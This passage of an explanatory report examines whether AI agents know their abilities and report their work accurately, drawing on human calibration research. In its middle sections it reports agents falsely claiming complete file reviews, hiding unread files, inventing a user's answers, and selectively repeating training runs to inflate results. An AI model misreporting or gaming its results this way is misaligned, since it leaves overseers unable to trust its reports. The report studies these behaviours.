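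The second model fitted better in both studies. At its best fit for grammar, someone with no correct answers misjudges 45% of her answers and someone with a perfect score misjudges 35%. For logic, the figures are 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 35%. The large samples provide strong evidence that low and high scorers differ in this way, but allowing for the difference reduced the model's squared error by only 1% in grammar and 1.6% in logic. Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, also analysed two samples of about 3,500 people who took grammar and logic tests. The effect added at most 7 to 9 percentile points of overestimation, and only for the 0.2% of people with the lowest scores.

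Weak performers probably do have less insight, then, but this explains little of the 50-point gap that made the effect famous. An agent could likewise be badly overconfident about the tasks it fails without being unusually bad at noticing its errors, if it starts from a high estimate and has only weak evidence about each task. The engineer could improve such estimates by giving the agent its record on past tasks, provided the agent uses it. If the agent can't recognise a faulty patch, she needs someone else to check its work.

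### How closely self-ratings follow ability

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses, each a statistical summary of many studies. The average correlation between self-rated and measured ability was 0.29. If both follow a bell curve, the better performer in a randomly chosen pair gives herself the higher rating about 59% of the time. The correlations ranged from 0.09 for nonverbal skills to 0.63 for language competence. Another meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found a similar average of 0.32.

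Most of these correlations compare people with one another, so they are more relevant to choosing whom to hire than to choosing which tasks to give someone, which is the engineer's problem if she already uses one agent. Zell and Krizan also found higher correlations when people rated a specific ability, and when the task was familiar, simple or objectively scored. If agents resemble people in this respect, she can expect a more reliable answer when she asks about the authentication fault than when she asks about debugging in general, and a less reliable one if the job is complex or unusual.

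### Three kinds of overconfidence

In 2008 the psychologists Don Moore and Paul Healy separated three errors that researchers had been calling overconfidence. Overestimation means thinking you did better than you did. Overplacement means exaggerating how you compare with others. Overprecision means being too sure that your belief is correct, and it can occur even when you underestimate yourself, as when a student is certain she failed an exam she passed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that asking how sure someone is of a single answer can't separate overestimation from overprecision.

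People tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Moore and Healy showed that the pattern often reverses when people compare themselves with others, so that they rank themselves too low on hard tasks and too high on easy ones. Suppose people expect to score 10 out of 20 on any quiz, then take a hard one on which everyone scores 4. Taking it gives them some evidence about their own score, so their estimate moves two-thirds of the way from 10 to the truth, to 6. They have less evidence about other people's scores, so that estimate moves only one-third of the way, to 8. They therefore overestimate their own score but believe they did worse than others.

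| Quiz | Everyone's true score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of others' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Easy | 16 | 14 | 12 |

On the hard quiz, people overestimate their own score by 2 but think they did worse than everyone else. On the easy quiz, they underestimate their score by 2 but think they did better. Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol erred the way people do on the easy quiz, underestimating their own speed but rating themselves faster than other agents. They would therefore have seemed overconfident if asked only to compare themselves with other agents, but modest if asked only to estimate their own time.

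### Separating insight from skill

Suppose two students each believe that all ten of their answers are right, but one has nine right and the other has one. If they mark their own tests, the first student's marks are accurate for nine answers and the second's for one, although neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Comparing strong and weak students by how accurately they mark themselves therefore exaggerates the difference in their insight. AUROC doesn't have this flaw, but it also tends to rise with skill, because someone with clearer evidence about the answer usually has clearer evidence about her mistakes.

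Psychologists deal with this by measuring skill and insight on the same scale. For a task with two possible answers, such as saying whether a scan shows a tumour, they measure skill with a number called d′ ("d-prime"). A doctor who guesses has a d′ of 0. If half the scans show a tumour and a doctor doesn't favour either answer, a d′ of 1 means she is right 69% of the time and a d′ of 2 means 84%.

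They then measure how well her confidence ratings separate her right answers from her wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce this separation if her ratings used all the information behind her answers. Suppose one doctor has a d′ of 2, another has a d′ of 1, and both have a meta-d′ of 1. The first doctor reads scans better, but her ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5, meaning her ratings reflect only half the skill her answers show. The second doctor's ratio is 1, meaning the ratings reflect all of the skill shown in the answers.

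A hospital that wants to know which scans need a second opinion needs ratings that separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever the ratio. The engineer needs the same for her bugs. The ratio matters more to researchers who ask whether weak models have poorer insight than their low skill alone would produce. This method doesn't apply directly to software repairs, which are open-ended, and differences in AUROC between strong and weak agents may partly reflect skill.

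Studies of human self-assessment usually ask people how confident they are. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) also treats a model's explicit statements as the true test of its metacognitive confidence. Ackerman's experiments relied on models' choices instead.

### The planning fallacy and the outside view

People often underestimate how long their projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, psychology students expected to finish their theses in 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. Even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as it could, their estimates averaged only 48.6 days.

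The usual explanation is that people take an "inside view". They imagine the steps of a plan and add up the time for each, but the plan leaves out illnesses, lost files and other problems that nobody can list in advance. The remedy is the "outside view", which starts from how similar cases turned out. A student would first find out how long other theses took, then adjust for what is special about hers, but only to the extent that such details have helped predict delays in the past.

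The same method works for probabilities. Suppose an agent gives a repair a 90% chance of working, but only 24 of 40 similar repairs have worked. An engineer taking the outside view starts at 60% and moves towards 90% only as far as the agent's past estimates have proved informative. The same adjustment corrects for the optimizer's curse. The engineer still has to decide which repairs count as similar, and a narrow class such as login faults may contain only three past repairs.

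Agents usually overestimate how long a task will take, whereas people tend to underestimate it. The outside view, which bases an estimate on how long similar tasks took, can still help because the engineer doesn't need to know the direction of the error to use it. The phone-app results in *Confidence Comes from Experience* support this.

### People and models on the same tasks

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, compared people with ChatGPT, Gemini (at first called Bard), Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The tasks were to answer trivia questions, predict American football results and Oscar winners, and identify hand-drawn sketches. According to Bittel's Carnegie Mellon University article on the study, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, both people and models tended to be overconfident before the tasks. Afterwards, people partly corrected their estimates,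 while the models, if anything, became more overconfident. In Cash's example of a typical case, people who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would then estimate about 16.

Gemini's results on the sketches were the most extreme. It predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20, identified 0.93, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.40. Kruger and Dunning's weakest students did something similar with the card puzzles. They had solved almost none, and those who were not given the lesson raised their estimates when they looked at their answers again. The contrast between people and models may therefore depend partly on whether they can do the task at all.

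People did not always judge themselves better than AI did. In a poster presenting earlier results, Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024) reported that ChatGPT's confidence in its football predictions was well calibrated on average, while people were slightly underconfident. Both had little ability to tell which of their predictions would be right.

The models in the study came out over a two-year period and are now old. Some newer models do judge their results better after a task than before it, as *EmbodiedMonitor* showed with household tasks.

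The hard-easy effect also appears in models. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to estimate the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. They calculated the true probabilities from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their confidence averaged 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

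When the best achievable chance of success fell by 10 points, overconfidence rose by about 1.7 points in models that reason at length and 7.3 points in the others. But this test is unusually favourable, because a model can work out the answer if it knows roughly how long people live. An agent has no comparable figures for its own failures at repairing software.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared models with people more directly in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* and found that three models adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of questions even less than people do. The models also changed their confidence when the prompt told them to answer as an expert, a layman, or a person of a particular race, gender or age, although their accuracy stayed the same. Starting a prompt with "you are an expert programmer" may therefore raise a model's confidence in its patch without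 improving the patch.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. It reports that weaker models were more overconfident, and that models were more overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog. This doesn't establish that the models lack insight in the way Kruger and Dunning proposed, because confidence that barely changes between languages would produce the same pattern. The paper's correlations don't help settle the question, because they are identical for models and for languages, and their sign implies that overestimation rises with performance, which is the opposite of the claimed effect.

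A new study by Don Moore may give a clearer comparison of people and language models. Both guessed how others had answered survey questions, then estimated their own performance and that of others, so Moore can measure all three kinds of overconfidence. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* invited forecasts of the results until November 30, 2026, and no results appear to be available yet.

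### What carries over to agents

When a system uses the same knowledge to do a task and to judge the result, a gap in that knowledge can both cause a mistake and hide it. Human studies suggest that this happens, but that overconfidence comes more from people starting with a high estimate of their own performance and barely adjusting it to the task. Kruger and Dunning expected knowledge gaps to distort self-assessment less where performance also depends on other things. A basketball coach may know how to dunk and know that he can't. Similarly, an AI agent might correctly predict that it will fail because it lacks access to a server, yet miss a flaw in its understanding of the code.

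A programmer who broke the login service last month will probably remember it, although Kruger and Dunning note that people seldom hear frank criticism and can blame a failure on something else. A language model doesn't normally retain earlier conversations. Unless the principal or the agent's software supplies the results, the model may give the same confident estimate after its hundredth failed migration as before its first. Even with those results, its estimates may not improve. In the contract game, for example, GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates.

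People also can't pool their experience the way copies of a model can. A programmer who tries to fix 100 bugs a year needs a year to establish a 60% success rate to within about 10 percentage points, and the result is weak evidence of her colleague's rate. If 100 firms each record 100 comparable attempted repairs by the same version of an agent, with the same tools and instructions, they can together establish the rate to within about one point. The copies share weaknesses, so each firm can also learn from faults that the others find.

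## Whether agents report accurately what they have done

A record pooled from 100 firms is useful only if the firms know which repairs worked. Many would learn this from the summary the agent normally writes at the end of a job. The engineer may read it, glance at the code and move on. When the next bug arrives, that summary is part of her evidence about what the agent can do.

Suppose an agent fixes 70 bugs out of 100, admits six of its 30 failures and reports the other 24 as fixed. An engineer who relies only on these reports will record a 94% success rate. With the values from the earlier example, she expects each repair she delegates to be worth 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 40 = 7.0, which is more than the 5 she gets by doing it herself. At the true rate of 70%, it is worth −5.0. She can't use this record to correct the agent's predictions of its own success either, because the outcomes in it are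 the agent's own claims. Agents often greatly overestimate the probability that a finished patch works, and their summaries can also be wrong about plain facts, such as which files they opened.

### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents accurately report what they have done, using OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. Agents had to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review a cloud infrastructure configuration (100), decide whether payments software was ready for release (221), vet mathematical proofs (240) and plan a software team's next few weeks (519). Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. The prompts put no pressure on the agents to hide anything and asked them to say how they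 had scoped their review.

A program used the transcript, which logs every tool call and its result, to work out what each agent had read. For each file, it found the lines that appear in no other file and counted the file as touched if at least one of them appeared in a tool result, even if a search returned only that line. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. It labelled the report an admission if it disclosed that the agent had not read everything, an omission if it left this out, and an explicit overclaim if it said that the agent had read everything. Smyth and colleagues call omissions and explicit overclaims misleading.

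Checking whether an agent's report is accurate doesn't require guessing its intent. An agent that opens one proof and says it read 240 has made a false statement, whether it meant to deceive, forgot or never kept count. The report can be false even if the review was good, since an agent could find every fault and still overstate how much it read.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). In their reports on those runs, they explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 cases (52.8%), did not mention the untouched files in 213 (27.5%) and admitted the gap in 152 (19.6%), so 80.4% of the reports were misleading. Even if agents also claimed a complete review in all 366 complete runs, only 366 of the 775 claims (47%) would be true.

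In the worst example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof and reported reading all 240 in full. Omissions were often harder to spot. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments software, but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, once reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the unread ones the main gap in its review. The transcript showed that it had opened all 74.

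| Model | Incomplete runs | Misleading reports among them | Explicit overclaims among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 65% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 67% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 75% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 76% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 82% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 83% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 85% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 85% | 63% |
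| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 90% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 95% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 96% | 56% |

Grok rarely claimed to have read everything, but it usually didn't mention that it had left some material unread. It would therefore look like the most honest model to an engineer who checked only for false statements. Stronger models were not clearly more candid. GPT-5.6 Sol finished more reviews than Terra, but when it hadn't finished, it was about as likely to mislead. Several of these models already have successors, which may report differently.

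### Subagents and missed defects

An agent can split a large review among subagents, helper agents that it starts itself. In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Agents completed 258 of 600 reviews without subagents and 405 of 600 with them. Among incomplete reviews, however, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% without subagents to 94% with them.

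The engineer would still be better off requiring subagents. Total misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because many more reviews were complete. But she shouldn't trust the agent's description of its coverage any more than before.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted between one and four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm that somebody had switched off. Runs with an explicit overclaim missed 58.2% of the defects and complete runs missed 32.4%, a ratio of 1.8. The difference comes from the unread files rather than the false claim. Agents reported 83% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and only 2% of the others. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%, although a user who reads the admission knows that there are files left to check. These runs missed more partly because many of them were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to spot, so the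 ratio of 1.8 also mixes tasks of different difficulty.

All five tasks involve reading many files, and Smyth and colleagues made them demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made Claude models look worse. The AI judge is a smaller concern. It judged each incomplete run eight times and gave the same label every time in 91% of cases. In the rest, its labels mostly varied between omission and explicit overclaim, which are both misleading. Human readers might still disagree with the judge, since this test only measured its consistency.

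### Reports from real work

Transluce, a research organisation that studies how AI systems behave, looked for the same problem in 8,600 real coding sessions. The sessions came from its own staff's work and from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers chose to share. An AI judge flagged a session if the agent's messages would make the work look better to the user than the evidence supported. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. A second model then argued against each severe verdict before it was finalised.

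Transluce found severe cases in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. In one, an agent had to ask the user sixteen questions about a product, but the tool for asking them was broken and returned only blanks. The agent wrote its own specific answers anyway and saved them as the user's decisions.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) also used SWE-chat in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* but reported a far higher figure. They checked 435 reports by hand against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of cases, where a user had challenged a claim and the agent had backed down, 69% of the claims overstated what the work had achieved. The agents had usually done real work. One agent, for example, merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the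 wrong repository.

Summaries also leave out most of the work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final messages with the logs of 5,115 SWE-chat sessions and found that the messages mentioned about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical message made four claims, so most of the omission is ordinary brevity. More worryingly, the amount a summary omits hardly indicates whether the code will need changes. Summaries left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code than in other sessions.

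### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Work | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Large file reviews | Hiding or denying that files went unread | 55% of all runs |
| Yang, He and colleagues | Real coding sessions | Any false or unsupported claim | 37% of reports |
| Transluce | Real coding sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% of sessions |

The 80.4% from OverclaimBench covers only incomplete runs. Out of all runs, the share of misleading reports is 55%.

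The gap between 37% and 1.8% comes largely from what the researchers counted. The kind of work can't be the main cause, since both figures describe sessions from the same collection. One agent in Yang, He and colleagues' study added four files to an existing six and reported a total of 14, which is a false claim but not a severe one. Transluce also tried hard to avoid false alarms and found omissions difficult to detect, so its figure is closer to a minimum for serious cases than to an estimate of how often agents misreport.

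The kind of work probably explains much of the remaining difference. Opening 240 proofs is tedious, and an agent can write a plausible report without doing it. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small coding tasks, each with a shortcut that made the work look finished. In 12 runs each, most of the 14 set-ups tested never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and the worst two did so twice. An engineer who delegates one small repair at a time should therefore expect fewer false reports than one who asks for a review of her whole codebase.

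For her own decisions, she needs the rate of errors serious enough to affect them. A wrong file count does her almost no harm. As an estimate of how often a report could lead her to release broken code, 37% is too high, but 1.8% may be too low if her tasks are long and hard to check.

### Overstated research results

The same problem appears in work that takes days. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's did not improve performance.

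Their write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. This is the optimizer's curse again, except that here the agent made the selection without the reader knowing. Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both also described their methods at length without making clear that they did little or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a check for false sentences alone could have passed them.

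### Forgetting, carelessness or training

Forgetting is unlikely to explain most of the OverclaimBench results. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so an agent may lose track of the early steps of a long job and misreport them. But the files for the largest task filled 76% of the smallest window among the commercial models, and those for the security audit filled only 3.5%. Yet in one such audit Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files, wrote "I read the full service source" and missed all four defects. If forgetting were the cause, agents should also make more false claims after reading more, but Smyth and colleagues found that they claimed full coverage roughly as often after reading under 10% of the material as after reading almost everything.

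Lost information is a more plausible explanation when subagents do the reading, because the main agent may see only their summaries. That could be why misleading reports became more common among the incomplete reviews in that experiment.

Another possibility is that the agent summarises carelessly, describing the job it was supposed to do instead of checking what it did. Smyth and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. When it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and said that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. It seems to have described the proof it expected to find.

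Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report a related pattern, in which the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its final message resembled the plan rather than the log. Part of this is built into their measure. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, a message can't match the plan better than it matches the log, so the score can be positive only if the agent has departed from the plan. The result is compatible with careless summarising but is only weak evidence for it.

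Smyth and colleagues discuss training at greater length than any other explanation for the overclaiming they measured. If a grader sees only the final report and gives 9 out of 10 to a false "I reviewed all 240 proofs" and 6 to a true "I reviewed 74", reinforcement learning makes the false report more likely, even if nobody wanted that. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. But they did not test whether this kind of reward caused the overclaiming in their own study.

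Epoch AI's transcripts are the best evidence against an innocent explanation, at least for those two runs. In them, both models recognised that the repeated runs would falsely raise their scores. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well, so it had neither forgotten nor misunderstood what it did. Owen and Bye still leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, and two runs can't establish how common it is.

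Models can also find many of these errors when asked. Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra other agents' reports and the records of their work. When asked to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% of those that human annotators had marked. When also given a guide to the common types of error, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. The record therefore usually contains the information needed for an accurate report. This is evidence against forgetting as the cause of the errors, but it is consistent with both carelessness and training.

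Carelessness should produce errors in both directions, so some agents that had read every file would report reading only some of them. OverclaimBench can't show whether this happens, because it labelled complete runs automatically, without judging what their reports said. Researchers could test the training explanation directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, with one copy's grader given only the final report and the other's also given the transcript. If only the copy graded without the transcript learned to overclaim, the reward would be the cause.

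The engineer can run a simpler test herself. Just before the agent writes its summary, her software can show it a list of the files it has not opened. If the false claims stop, the agent had lost track of which files it had opened or had not checked, and showing it the list is an easy fix. If they continue, reminders are not enough, and she will have to judge its past work from records that the agent doesn't write.

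## Whether models know their abilities from the inside, and what training changes

The engineer can check an agent's report of finished work against a log, but she has no log for work it hasn't done yet, so it matters what the agent bases its estimate on. It might use the bug report, as any reader could. It might rely on text about older models, as Variengien suggests models do when they rate their general ability. Or it might have access to information about itself that outsiders can't see, which is usually called introspection. If it does, she has a reason to ask this agent instead of a cheaper or more neutral system.

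### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to tell these apart. Two models are trained on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, and both then predict how the first model will behave. If the first model predicts better, it must be using information that the examples don't contain.

The questions were simple. For example, a model might have to state the second letter of the answer it would give if asked to continue a list of animals. The researchers asked for a letter because a model could name the animal just by continuing the list. The models had to reply at once, without writing out any reasoning.

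At first, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned them, training them further on a narrower set of 30,000 examples. On new sets of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B then predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, after training on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. General ability can't explain the result, because each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

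*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another explanation, that the two models simply differ. Someone who thinks "cat" is the obvious animal to name will predict her own answer better than a stranger's, without looking inward. An experiment by Binder and colleagues partly addresses this. They changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour (35.4%) more often than its old behaviour (21.7%), although nobody had trained it to predict the new answers. But that training could also have changed which answers seem obvious to it.

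Even if these results show introspection, they are limited evidence that a model can predict how it will do on a software repair. The models failed to beat the simple guesser at predicting the length of a reply or the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by computing its answer internally and then reading off a property such as the second letter. That could work for one word, but a repair takes many steps, and most of them depend on test results and error messages that don't exist yet. Models also had no advantage in predicting themselves on a question closer to competence, whether a model would abandon its answer after a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this correctly about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly about Llama 76.5% of the time.

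An agent that can predict its answer may still not know whether the answer is right. It could predict every line of its patch and not know that the patch will fail, because that depends on the login service. Kadavath and colleagues used P(IK) to test directly whether models can tell that their answers are right, and found that each model had only a small advantage on the questions that it alone could answer.

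### Injected concepts

In the concept-injection experiments mentioned earlier, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's activations, then asked the model about its own state. Because the researcher knows which concept was added, a correct report is hard to dismiss as a plausible invention. Models sometimes detected the injected concept and named it. Some could also tell their own words from words inserted into their replies. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

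What a model reports about its internal state can depend heavily on how it is asked. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied that anything had happened, although its activations contained clear signs that it had detected the injection. Adding accurate information to the prompt about how introspection in AI might work raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 points. An agent that reports no doubts about a repair may therefore have relevant information in its activations that its answer leaves out. That would fit the earlier finding that a probe on Qwen3-8B ranked mathematics questions much better than the model's stated numbers did.

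But noticing an injection may not require introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulation of the text they were reading, which suggests that they detect unusual things in general rather than tampering specifically. In a second type of experiment, models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, and simple classifiers that saw only the input text did just as well.

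Shiller repeated the injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Those explanations accounted for much of the apparent ability, which weakens the case for introspection but doesn't settle the question. The models most likely to introspect are commercial ones whose activations only their developers can access, so Shiller argues that researchers at those companies now have to show that their models are different.

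An agent's warning that something is odd could help the engineer even if it didn't count as introspection and the agent couldn't tell whether the oddity was in its activations or in the bug report. The warning would only need to come more often before failures than before successes. The injection experiments test whether a model detects a planted concept, so they don't measure whether it can foresee a mistake.

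For her purposes, the most useful definition comes from *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, which counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models appeared to introspect about their temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, but failed this stricter test. The engineer can apply the same standard by giving another model the bug report and the same amount of computation. If its estimates are as accurate as the agent's, she gains nothing by asking the agent about itself.

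### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

Training affects what a model does when it is unsure, whatever the model can detect about itself. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace confident false statements, or hallucinations, to two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, their analysis predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

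Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual grading discourages this. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that is 10% sure of a birthday would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed grade answers only as right or wrong. One of the nine is SWE-bench, the source of the repair tasks described earlier, which gives an agent no credit for declining a repair.

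Their remedy is to make errors cost something. The instructions name a confidence level t, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which doesn't match its own formula and would put the cut-off at two-thirds.) At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should respond "I don't know".

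This is the same calculation as the engineer's break-even probability. With her threshold of 0.90, the penalty would be 9, which matches the nine-to-one odds she needs. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state t so that a model can be more cautious about answering when the penalty for errors is larger.

The argument explains guessing better than it explains an estimate of 92%. A student can guess on an exam and still say afterwards that it was a guess. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model could likewise answer every question and report a 10% chance of being right whenever someone asked. The grade doesn't depend on that number, so this training doesn't keep it accurate.

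### Rewarding accurate confidence

A grader can also score the number itself. The Brier score is a natural choice, because a system gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of success, and the proof is short. Suppose an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first part of the last line depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q = p. A proper scoring rule is any score that, like this one, rewards stating the true probability.

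In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to give an answer and a confidence. The model earns one point if the answer is right, and loses the squared error of its confidence whether or not the answer is right. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The expected reward is 0.64 for an answer with an 80% chance of being right and 0.25 for one with a 50% chance, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

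The point for a right answer is necessary because, with only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Even with the point, some other proper scoring rules would sometimes reward this more than an honest attempt. Under the logarithmic score, for example, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would earn 0.

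The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
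|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Pretraining only | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other sets | Right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | Reward with Brier term | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got the same scores as if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. At 63% accuracy, constant 100% confidence gives a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. On the six other sets, this training made calibration worse than it was after pretraining alone. Such confidence levels are like System A's, so a record of past results couldn't have made them more informative.

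Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy and made the ranking useful. The gain is smaller than the fall in calibration error suggests, though. Assigning 62% confidence to every HotpotQA question would have given a Brier score of 0.24, compared with the trained model's 0.21. On unfamiliar questions, the model's calibration error was still 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. A second model, trained on mathematics, showed the same pattern, with a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 under the ordinary reward.

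Prompting improved calibration much less than the new reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence number, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. Most of this improvement therefore depends on how the developer trains the model, and an engineer who uses a commercial agent can't get it by changing the prompt.

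### What a model learns from its own results

Calibration training works less well on unfamiliar questions, and Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, offer a reason. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, with some topics held back for testing. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on the held-back topics. Some of the gain may come from a change in how the researchers measured confidence, because they used the models' stated numbers before training and a probe on their activations afterwards.

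The trained confidence followed both accuracy, which is the probability the model gives to the right option, and consistency, which is how far it concentrates its probability on any single option. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Here is how the two compare on three hypothetical questions with four options each.

| Question | Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
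|---|---|---|---|
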